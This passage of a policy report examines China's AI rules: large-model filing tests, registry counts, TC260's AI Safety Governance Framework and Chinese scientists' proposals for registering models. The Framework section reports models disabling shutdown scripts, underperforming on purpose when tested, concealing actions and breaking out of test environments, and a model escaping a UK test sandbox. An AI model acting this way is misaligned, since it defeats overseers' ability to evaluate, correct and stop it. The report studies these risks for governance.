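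The political share of the test depends on which risks are counted as political. Three of the 31 risks directly concern the political order: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and undermining national unity. They account for at least 150 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks, or about 13 per cent. The full "socialist core values" group accounts for 35 per cent, but it also includes subjects that many other governments restrict, such as terrorist propaganda and pornography. Adding the discrimination group raises the share to 75 per cent. All of the keyword minimums fall in these two groups.

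The 31 risks include none of the dangerous capabilities that international safety proposals address, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, deceiving developers, or escaping their control. Some dangerous requests could fall under other headings; instructions for making a bomb, for example, might count as promoting violence or endangering people's health. But the test would then show only whether the chatbot gives the instructions, and a model that refuses may still be able to produce them. A safety evaluator would also want to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards or connected it to other software.

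The standard contains some technical security measures. Developers must look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, and monitor users' input for attacks. They must also plan for emergencies and have a system for repeating their safety assessment after an important update. These measures, which a foreign safety institute would recognise as good practice, mainly protect the service from outsiders and do not measure the dangers of the model itself. TC260 deals with more catastrophic risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding and has no pass marks like the standard's.

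How strictly officials apply the standard is also uncertain. In a note to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

### Registration or licensing

Scholars have disagreed about whether filing a large model amounts to registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who relied on lawyers' observations and wrote that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. It also quotes Sheehan, who wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure. Licensing would let the government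 decide which models the public can use, rather than only keep a record of them.

Zhang's argument is stronger on legal form. The CAC cannot create a licence through its own rules, and Article 17 refers only to assessment and filing. Article 23, added in the final text, requires providers to obtain a licence where a law or administrative regulation calls for one. That addition would be odd if Article 17 already required a licence for every public chatbot.

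The evidence about practice supports Sheehan. Bit Wise concluded from the 2024 interviews that regulators get access to models before launch and can keep them offline if they dislike the results. By Wang Youhai's test, that makes the filing a licence in effect. App stores were already referring to licences in 2023. Two lawyers at Han Kun, Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, report that on 31 July 2023 a leading store removed nearly a hundred apps offering services related to ChatGPT. The operator told developers that they lacked the licences required in China, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It cited the deep synthesis rules because the Measures would not take effect for another two weeks.

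The more recent sources do not treat this as much of a puzzle. Pi and colleagues treat filing as a condition of market access and add that those responsible for an unfiled service can face criminal liability in extreme cases. Legal 500 likewise tells companies to complete filing before launch. Enforcement has also become more active. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those that had not been filed, and in June it opened a platform for the public to report violations.

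Pi and colleagues' evidence is newer, but they could not observe the testing, so the interviews from 2024 are still the more direct evidence of what happens during it. The CAC may have relaxed the process since then. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering fully reviewing only high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and reduce its cost to companies. Registration of applications that use filed models has grown, which is consistent with that promise but does not show that officials have stopped testing the underlying models.

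"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of large-model filing for public chatbots, but filing lacks the protections of a real licence. For example, a company in its fourth round of corrections has no formal refusal to challenge.

### The official counts

The CAC publishes separate totals for filing and registration. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, and local regulators had registered 435 applications or functions that call a filed model. These totals include 446 filings and 330 registrations from 2025, so there were 302 filings and 105 registrations at the end of 2024. Registrations therefore grew much faster in percentage terms.

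Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice reports 72 and 49 for March and April. Adding these to the totals through 2025 gives 868 filed services and 530 registered applications by the end of April 2026. New filings averaged about 30 a month over those four months, down from 37 in 2025.

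These numbers are small compared with the 5,822 entries in the algorithm registry, about 5,100 of which concern generative AI. One reason is that the registry counts algorithms, and a single product can have several. A company may also file the same model twice. According to Bit Wise, Baidu filed Ernie once as a service provider for its public app and website and once as a technical supporter for its business customers. The registry is also the first and easier stage of the process, and many products never go beyond it.

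Even without the technical supporters, the registry has around 3,900 entries for generative AI services, more than three times the number of filed services and registered applications combined at the end of 2025. Some of the difference probably comes from products still waiting for approval, and some from simple tools that regulators never asked to take the second step. The totals do not show how much each contributes. A foreign body that received both lists would need the CAC to explain how they relate before it could use either to estimate the size of China's AI industry.

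Neither list covers every Chinese model. In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public, in which case they had no reason to file. A company's most capable model would also be missing if the company had not offered it to the public.

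### Rules added since 2023

China has since added several rules without replacing the Measures. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI that promises support for research, better ethics rules and closer monitoring of risks. AI Safety in China interprets it as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers. Under labelling rules that took effect in September 2025, AI-generated content must carry a visible label and an identifier in its metadata. Rules for human-like companion services followed in July 2026. According to Legal 500, their providers must make clear that the user is dealing with AI, guard against emotional dependence, and send the provincial regulator a safety assessment when the service changes significantly or passes a threshold such as one million registered users. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence,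 the government has issued only a policy document, in May 2026. It calls for a clear division between decisions reserved for the user and those an agent may make alone. China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and the State Council promised in May 2026 to speed it up, but the government had not published a draft by the middle of the year.

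### Whether outsiders could use the same tests

Large-model filing supports the familiarity claim better than the algorithm registry does. Hundreds of Chinese services have gone through a procedure in which the developer gives officials access to an unreleased product and changes it at their request. If the lawyers are right about outsourcing, some developers have also given access to testers from outside the government. Chinese companies therefore already know how to provide the test accounts an international body might ask for. The body could use these accounts to query models from abroad, which would be far less intrusive than sending inspectors to a data centre.

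The companies submit to testing because they cannot otherwise reach the Chinese public, not because they are enthusiastic about it. An international body could not give them access to that market unless Beijing agreed. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may avoid the delay by concentrating on business customers or launching abroad first. If they do, they accept testing as a condition of entering one market and would probably try to avoid a second test that brought them no benefit.

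The content of the tests is another obstacle. TC260 could fairly easily add questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks to the existing banks and set a pass mark for them, although measuring what a model can do without its safeguards would require new methods and deeper access. But the present files would be awkward to share. A list of 10,000 blocked keywords is a detailed guide to what the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, and the test questions show how they expect a chatbot to discuss Chinese politics. Beijing would have a reason to withhold these files even from a body it trusted with commercial secrets. Any declaration to an international register would need a separate safety section without the political material.

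This case also supports the sovereignty claim, because every known tester is a Chinese authority or works for one. Shared national lists would pose no difficulty, as the CAC already publishes the names of the services that pass. Checked declarations would require Beijing to let someone else use the test accounts and the Measures to cover models that the public cannot yet use. International licensing would require the CAC to share its most valuable power under this system, which is to delay a model's release until the regulator is satisfied.

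## The TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers dangers that the filing tests leave out, such as help with building weapons and loss of human control. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024, in Chinese and English. If China already uses terms for AI risks that a future international register would share, they are most likely to be in this document.

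### Guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work, and the drafters included companies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. The announcement presents the first two versions as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international AI rules. The Framework's stated purpose is therefore partly diplomatic, although a domestic regulator directs it.

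In a state television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up to a company, although no law compels the company to follow it. The English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Companies that need the CAC's approval for their next chatbot therefore have good reason to take it into account. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

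The Framework matches risks with measures against them. For example, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the risk that AI could help people without expert training to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The technical countermeasures are to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets and to trace what customers end up using a system for. A chapter on governance adds measures for the state and industry, such as grading systems by risk and sharing information about threats. The document then gives guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

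SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, notes that version 2.0 kept this structure but added detail throughout. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also keeps it, sorting risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and "derivative" risks to society as a whole, such as AI escaping human control.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
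|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility, under ethical risks | A governing principle, with emergency shut-offs among the remedies | The same principle, now centred on AI agents; a warning about self-improving AI |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Less skill needed to make weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons | Loss of control over weapons knowledge, including what a model retrieves from outside sources | A separate class of cyber risks, including attacks that agents start themselves |
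| Risk grading | A recommendation without a method | Three factors: intelligence, application and scale | The same factors, with an appendix on grading |
| International cooperation | A UN institution, existing forums and a possible safety alliance | Information sharing on emerging threats | The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and aligned rules and standards |

### Loss of control and weapons

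The 2024 framework covered loss of control in one sentence at the end of its list of ethical risks. TC260 described AI that might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The two technical countermeasures for ethical risks did not fit this scenario well. One was to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and the other was to equip AI in critical sectors with emergency controls.

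A year later, TC260 treated loss of control more seriously in version 2.0. The new version added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival. The remedies also became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that people are to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and that the framework suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

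In the preface to Version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The warning is cautious and comes with no limit on such research, but it concerns work inside AI laboratories, which the filing rules mostly exempt.

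A box in the risk chapter draws on industry reports to describe unexpected autonomous behaviour. Some models, told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. Large-model filing has the same weakness, since a model that behaves differently when tested could pass easily.

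Senior officials were using similar language by then. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control. Principle 1.5 of version 3.0 repeats that list almost word for word. On 10 September, four days before the release, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. TC260 is therefore no longer alone in raising loss of control, although it would probably have repeated Xi's wording whatever its members thought of it.

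The main change on weapons came in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer consider its passage on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. TC260 was also concerned that extremists could get such knowledge from a model that looks up outside documents while it answers. The main countermeasure is still to exclude sensitive data from training, but retrieval weakens it because a model can look up information that was left out of its training data.

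Version 3.0 gives more space to cyberattacks. TC260 expects attackers with little skill to launch complex operations using plain-language instructions, and warns that an agent given a legitimate task may attack a system that blocks it without being told to. The day before the release, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Beijing thus has a practical reason to want information about other countries' models. A register could provide it if China were willing to share the same information about its own models.

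The risk chapter also reflects disputes with the United States. TC260 criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models, which anyone can download, so this criticism applies mainly to American companies. TC260 criticises open models at least as strongly, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can repair flaws in every copy. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both list foreign export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain. These controls would complicate any register that recorded computing power, because a list of the chips behind each Chinese model would interest American export-control officials as much as safety researchers.

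### Grading without numbers

In version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", as well as systems in particular industries. It wanted these systems to have safety protection from design through maintenance. The registration recommendation is the Framework's most direct link to international registration. Unlike the public opinion test in the filing rules, the capacity threshold would cover a powerful model that the public has never used.

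TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and did not name the agency that would keep the register. The CAC has not adopted registration by capability in its filing rules. But TC260, which works under the CAC's direction, proposed it in an official document with an English translation, so the idea is neither new to Beijing nor purely foreign.

Version 1.0 also recommended that China classify and grade AI systems, but it did not explain how. Version 2.0 introduced three factors: how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer describe the result as high-level and somewhat bureaucratic. TC260 wanted sector regulators to adapt it, so a hospital system and a factory robot could be graded on different scales. Ten days after releasing Version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

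The same three factors appear in principle 1.2 of version 3.0, where TC260 says that the measures against a risk should match its grade. The first factor would be the most useful to an international safety body, because the other two concern how people use a system and would reveal little about a model still in the laboratory. Governments would need a common measure of the first factor before they could compare entries, since two countries could both report a model of "high" intelligence and mean different things. Figures for training compute would at least be in the same unit.

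### Cooperation between states

In Version 1.0, TC260 supported an international AI institution within the United Nations and cooperation through APEC (the Asia-Pacific economic forum), the G20 and BRICS. It proposed studying a safety alliance that would give developing countries a stronger voice, and encouraged companies to share good practice and write international standards together. It did not specify what governments would have to disclose in the forums it listed, and not all of those forums were suited to the subject. In late 2025, AI Safety in China observed that APEC's discussions of AI had centred more on development than on safety or governance.

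In the same document's technical measures, TC260 reminded companies that AI services they provide across borders must follow the rules on data flows, and that models and algorithms they supply abroad must comply with export controls. These rules could make it harder for outsiders to examine a Chinese model. Neither forbids a declaration to an international body, but a company would have to comply with them before sending that body its files.

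Principle 1.4 of version 3.0 is shorter and puts WAICO first. TC260 wants to make full use of the new organisation and other "authoritative, open" platforms, and to align countries' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It hopes a global framework with broad consensus will follow soon. Principle 1.5 adds that countries should build consensus on preventing loss of control. Neither principle mentions a register, a duty to report to another government or foreign inspection. Aligned technical standards would be the most useful of these proposals for a register, because governments need common definitions before they can compare models.

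One change in the opening statement of principles bears on the sovereignty claim. In 2024 the statement included a commitment to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests". By 2026 TC260 had removed that phrase and added a commitment to study shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. It had also added threats to human survival and development to the list of dangers that call for timely measures, which already covered threats to national security and the public interest. The deletion is only weak evidence, because Chinese diplomats still defend sovereignty elsewhere, but a committee determined to present AI safety as purely a matter of national control would be unlikely to have made it.

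### Who checks a company's work

The first version left most of the checking to companies. TC260 advised developers to test their models regularly, try them out in sandboxes (closed environments where mistakes do no harm) and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. Service providers were to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the authorities. TC260 also called for a mechanism for developers and providers to share threat information, and for emergency plans and drills.

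In 2025 TC260 called for an AI safety assessment system, a recommendation Sheehan and Singer single out as important. They add that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature everywhere, and that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

When version 3.0 came out, experts close to the CAC described a system of layered checks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Li added that tests should change as the technology does and continue throughout a system's life. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the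 strength of models' safeguards.

This resembles a system of checked declarations. The Straits Times also reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent researchers testing open models. The experts did not mention foreign testers, and by Li's account the regulator does the final review. He did mention multilateral cooperation, but in connection with helping developing countries build AI capacity and offering the world a practical reference.

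Foreign testers may not need Beijing's agreement to test some Chinese models, because any competent institute can download and test a model whose weights have been published. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. International checks would add the most for models that Chinese companies keep private, and for training records, which published weights do not contain.

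### How far guidance becomes a duty

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the Framework into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States does with a comparable voluntary framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cite labels on AI-generated content, which TC260 recommended in both visible and hidden form in September 2024. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put the first Framework into practice, and some of its labelling standards were in force within nine months. Little more than a year after the recommendation, the CAC had also made labelling a legal duty and added it to the filing process.

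Labelling was an easy case, though. The 2023 generative AI measures already required labels on images and video, so the Framework may have recorded what the CAC planned to do anyway. Labels also help the authorities control information, which Sheehan and Singer identify as the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far. A harder test is whether a risk that matters mostly to safety researchers can also move from the Framework into binding rules.

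Version 1.0 of the framework clearly describes the risk from models' knowledge of weapons and proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets, a measure that a standard could easily include. But a developer can complete the tests in GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind large-model filing, without measuring what a model knows about nerve agents. Officials could still ask about nerve agents in their own unpublished tests, but no known rule requires them to.

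Timing explains part of this gap, since the technical document behind the standard came out seven months before the first Framework. But two versions of the Framework had covered weapons by the time the standard took effect. TC260 wrote all of these documents, so it must have known about weapons risks. It may have considered tests for them too difficult to standardise, or the CAC may have wanted to keep the filing process focused on content.

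On loss of control, the May 2026 policy document on AI agents calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times, but it is not a binding regulation. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. The report pairs 11 threats with countermeasures. It deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also covers ways for people to intervene in a running system. Reports like this often come before standards, but the filing tests still contain nothing comparable.

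The closest binding duty is the ethics review for highly autonomous systems, but it is separate from filing and gives the CAC no entry to pass to an international register.

The grading standard could carry both risks further. If TC260 defined measurable levels of intelligence and the CAC asked companies to state their model's level when they file, the CAC would have roughly the information that a foreign safety body wants.

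### A shared vocabulary in a domestic document

On the more hopeful of two views about the Framework's value for international registration, it gives China a vocabulary of AI risks that a register could use. The terms are close to those of Western safety researchers, and experts from both sides have already worked with them. According to AI Safety in China, an expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed a global framework for AI safety. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and about 40 experts contributed. It covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which also appear in TC260's document. State media have encouraged this view. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, presented version 2.0 to foreign readers of *Science and Technology Daily*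 as guidance for the world.

Sheehan and Singer considered this view and concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers. Their reasons included the standards that had followed from version 1.0 and the occasion of version 2.0's release. TC260 published it during a domestic cybersecurity week. The UN General Assembly met the following week, but China used those meetings to promote a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. In their view, the Framework lets China lead by example but does not prepare for any specific international agreement. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same domestic event, shortly before a summit between Xi and Donald Trump. This timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose, because TC260 usually releases the Framework on that date.

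Their interpretation fits the text better. Version 3.0's cooperation principles call for exchange, aligned rules and consensus, and direct international work to WAICO. Geopolitechs predicted something similar when version 2.0 appeared, expecting the CAC to concentrate on its domestic system while the new organisation represented China abroad. If the work is divided this way, diplomats would have to propose any international registration, and TC260 would at most supply the technical definitions.

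The framework's vocabulary is informative even though its purpose is domestic. Sheehan and Singer argue that a document for Chinese ministries and developers is more likely to reflect what officials really think than one for foreign audiences. TC260 has put loss of control into guidance that may shape Chinese companies' future obligations, whereas a diplomat can mention it in a speech without consequence. This is moderate evidence for the familiarity claim, but only for familiarity with the ideas, not with the practice of reporting to outsiders.

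The Framework would be most useful for state declarations. Once governments had agreed on thresholds, its risk classes could serve as headings for the safety section that the present filings lack. Checked declarations would require foreigners to take the role that Li gives to third parties, but the principles of version 3.0 don't give them that role. Nor do those principles support international licensing. Incident reports might be the easiest to start with, because TC260 already advises providers to report incidents to the authorities, and version 2.0 calls for countries to share information about new threats. The CAC could pass on a short account of what went wrong without handing over a company's file or even naming the model.

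## Chinese experts' proposals for registering advanced models

TC260's principles on cooperation do not mention an international register, but some of China's best-known computer scientists have publicly asked for advanced models to be registered. They did so at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where registration was among the scientists' demands at the first three of five meetings held between 2023 and 2026.

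### National registers and an international audit

The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from an AI research centre at Berkeley, contains the scientists' statement in English and Chinese. They recommended that governments require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold, including copies and modified versions of open-source models. They gave no figure for the threshold. Registration was meant to help governments see emerging risks that they were missing.

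Such a register would cover much that Chinese filing leaves out. Under the 2023 measures, a developer files only when it offers a service to the mainland public, whereas the scientists wanted creating a powerful model to trigger registration. The English and Chinese versions differ slightly on a related demand. The English says developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their most advanced systems will not cross agreed red lines. The Chinese adds that they do this to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds more like a domestic licence.

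The Oxford proposal does not require any government to show its register to another, so it would not create even a system of shared national lists. Governments that used the same threshold could, however, compare their lists more easily.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a more demanding plan. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists asked for immediate domestic registration of training runs as well as models, with thresholds based on computing power or capability. Registering training runs lets a government learn about a model before it exists. The scientists also wanted registration to let governments stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models.

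They then proposed that regulators in different countries adopt aligned requirements, that an international audit check whether each country's rules met the common standard, and that access to global markets depend on the result. The auditors would examine a country's laws rather than its models, so this is not international licensing in the usual sense. But if a country failed the audit, all its AI companies could lose access to foreign markets, a much heavier penalty than a report that the country had broken an agreement.

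### The Venice design

The third statement, from Venice in September 2024, describes most fully how national registers and an international body would work together. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a notice from Tsinghua University's research institute AIR, reproduces it in both languages. National safety authorities would commit to model registration, disclosures, incident reports and emergency plans. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of safety measures, including registration.

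The body would also help the authorities develop and audit safety rules across countries. Noema printed "eventual auditing" where the official English text has only "auditing", so some of those involved may have thought of audits as a later step. Market access was less prominent than in Beijing, and the scientists mentioned it only as an example of the incentives states could use to enforce the standards.

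Under this design, each country would keep its own register. Developers would show their own authorities that their models are safe, and the international body would check that each country had adequate rules. The statement does not propose giving the body a copy of every entry or a veto over any model.

An audit of this kind would reveal fewer secrets than an inspection. Auditors could learn from published law, without requesting any company's file, that China has a filing duty, that the duty depends on a service's influence on the public, and that research is exempt. To find out how officials apply the rules, they would also need material such as records of the tests that provincial offices run on chatbots. Beijing might object less to disclosing secrets than to letting foreigners judge Chinese law inadequate.

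The scientists also called for research into methods that would let one state verify another's safety claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". The Venice plan could therefore begin with shared lists or state declarations and add verification later.

In the Chinese translation, as in the English, the international body ensures that states adopt registration, so the Chinese signatories did not endorse a weaker text. Both the Oxford and the Venice translations use *zhuce* (注册), an ordinary word for registering, rather than *beian*, the term for the filing that Chinese AI companies already do. Neither statement presents China's filing system as a model for the proposal.

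The idea of registering models may have come from outside China. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry of large models, signed the first four IDAIS statements, and her co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar signed the one from Venice. This does not prove that they introduced the idea, but it is a reason not to treat the statements as a product of China's experience with filing. Prominent Chinese experts also signed, however, which shows that they found registration acceptable.

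### Who signed

The table lists the signatories of the first four statements who worked at Chinese institutions. Some have since changed posts. The list is based mainly on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Signatory | Post | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences; Turing Award winner | All four |
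| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | All four |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Fu Ying | Director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
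| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of the Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing, Venice |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor at Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of Zhipu AI | Beijing |
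| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance | Beijing |
| Edward Tian | Chairman of China Broadband Capital and AsiaInfo | Beijing |
| He Tianxing | Assistant professor at Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai |
| Lu Chaochao | Research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist of Zhipu AI | Venice |
| Yang Chao | Research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
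| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Shanghai |
| Hu Naying | Senior business executive at the same CAICT institute | Shanghai |
| Xu Wei | Professor at Tsinghua | Shanghai |
| Gao Qiqi | Professor at Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Pan Xudong | Associate professor at Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Fu Jie | Research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai |
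| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder of Stepfun | Shanghai |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive of Concordia AI | Shanghai |

Most of these people work at universities or research institutes, and none is listed as holding a post at the CAC. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, probably has the closest ties to Chinese diplomacy. Two senior figures from Zhipu AI and ByteDance, which both develop large models, signed the Beijing statement, endorsing a register that could cover their own companies' training runs.

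### Shanghai and London

Registration became less prominent after Venice. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people and escape control. According to the IDAIS organisers' summary, the scientists called for safety assurances from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines", with an international body coordinating standards and verification. The summary does not mention a register, but verification would make the proposal similar to a system of checked declarations. Inspectors would need to know which models to check, and a register is the obvious way to provide that information.

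The fifth statement, signed in London in April 2026, proposes neither a register nor international checks on states. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories, who were worried about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the text, given in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they ask leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate models for these dangers. Governments and developers would agree on cyber capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make this binding, but the signatories did not specify whether it would be a treaty or an arrangement within each country.

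China could adopt much of the London plan through large-model filing, since officials already test chatbots before launch and can delay them. Officials would need different tests and would have to cover models whose weights developers publish for download. The scientists singled out these models because nobody can recall them after publication. None of this would require China to report to an international body. The statement does call for leading AI countries to arrange to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks, but that would not involve sharing a record of models.

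The most detailed Chinese endorsements of registration date from 2024, and the later statements do not expand on them. This does not prove that the Chinese scientists lost interest in registration, since each meeting had its own subject, and a statement about imminent cyberattacks would naturally focus on defences and testing.

### Licences and a power to suspend AI development

Chinese legal scholars have proposed stronger domestic controls. AI Safety in China reports that two groups have written model AI laws. One group, led by Zhou Hui, who works on cyber and information law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require licences for a list of high-risk activities. A frontier developer would need permission before carrying out any activity on the list. If the National People's Congress passed such a law, officials would openly have the licensing power that they now exercise over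 public chatbots under the name of filing.

In a later essay, Zhou went further and called for a comprehensive law covering AI from design and training to retirement, which would regulate models still in the laboratory. He also argues for further measures that would let the State Council, China's central government, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies as a "safety valve". He cites scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and he would set strict criteria for using this power to prevent abuse.

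The licence and the safety valve are both forms of state control, not international registration, but they could help China carry out an international agreement. For example, if governments agreed to stop a dangerous training run, Beijing would need legal authority to order a Chinese company to comply, and Zhou's safety valve would provide that authority.

It is uncertain whether China will pass a comprehensive AI law. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs one now. There is no official draft, so a licensing scheme based on his proposals is not close to adoption.

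### The World Internet Conference proposal

The expert report that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference has closer ties to the regulator. China Daily (2025) reported its release on 8 November 2025 at the conference's annual summit in Wuzhen. Zeng had signed the first three IDAIS statements. The Chinese text by Zeng Yi, Wang Zhengqi and colleagues lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and CAICT, as well as experts from Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil. Two of the conference's staff were also on the drafting team.

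The experts want the United Nations at the centre of global AI safety. According to AI Safety in China's summary of their reasoning, only a small group of countries now takes part in cross-border safety evaluations of frontier models, and a UN system would let more countries join. They propose joint restrictions on the use of AI in sensitive areas such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also propose cross-border early warning, with shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, and emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and halting a model's deployment.

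These proposals overlap with several forms of international registration. An early warning system would require governments to declare at least some facts about their most capable models, and shared testing platforms could let outsiders check those facts. The emergency procedures matter most for sovereignty. They would be a form of coordination if each government decided whether to halt its own models, but a UN body that could order a halt would have a power close to that of a licensing agency.

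In the report, Zeng and colleagues also describe how the IAEA combines strict inspections with technical assistance, which they regard as a useful precedent for making states' compliance with AI agreements credible. They also point to aviation and shipping, where international organisations set common standards and supervise compliance. But they warn against copying these systems outright, because AI spreads across more fields and its risks are harder to define. Their interest in learning from inspection is significant because the report comes from a conference so close to the CAC, though learning from the IAEA is a much smaller step than agreeing to its methods.

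### How Chinese authors connect domestic and international rules

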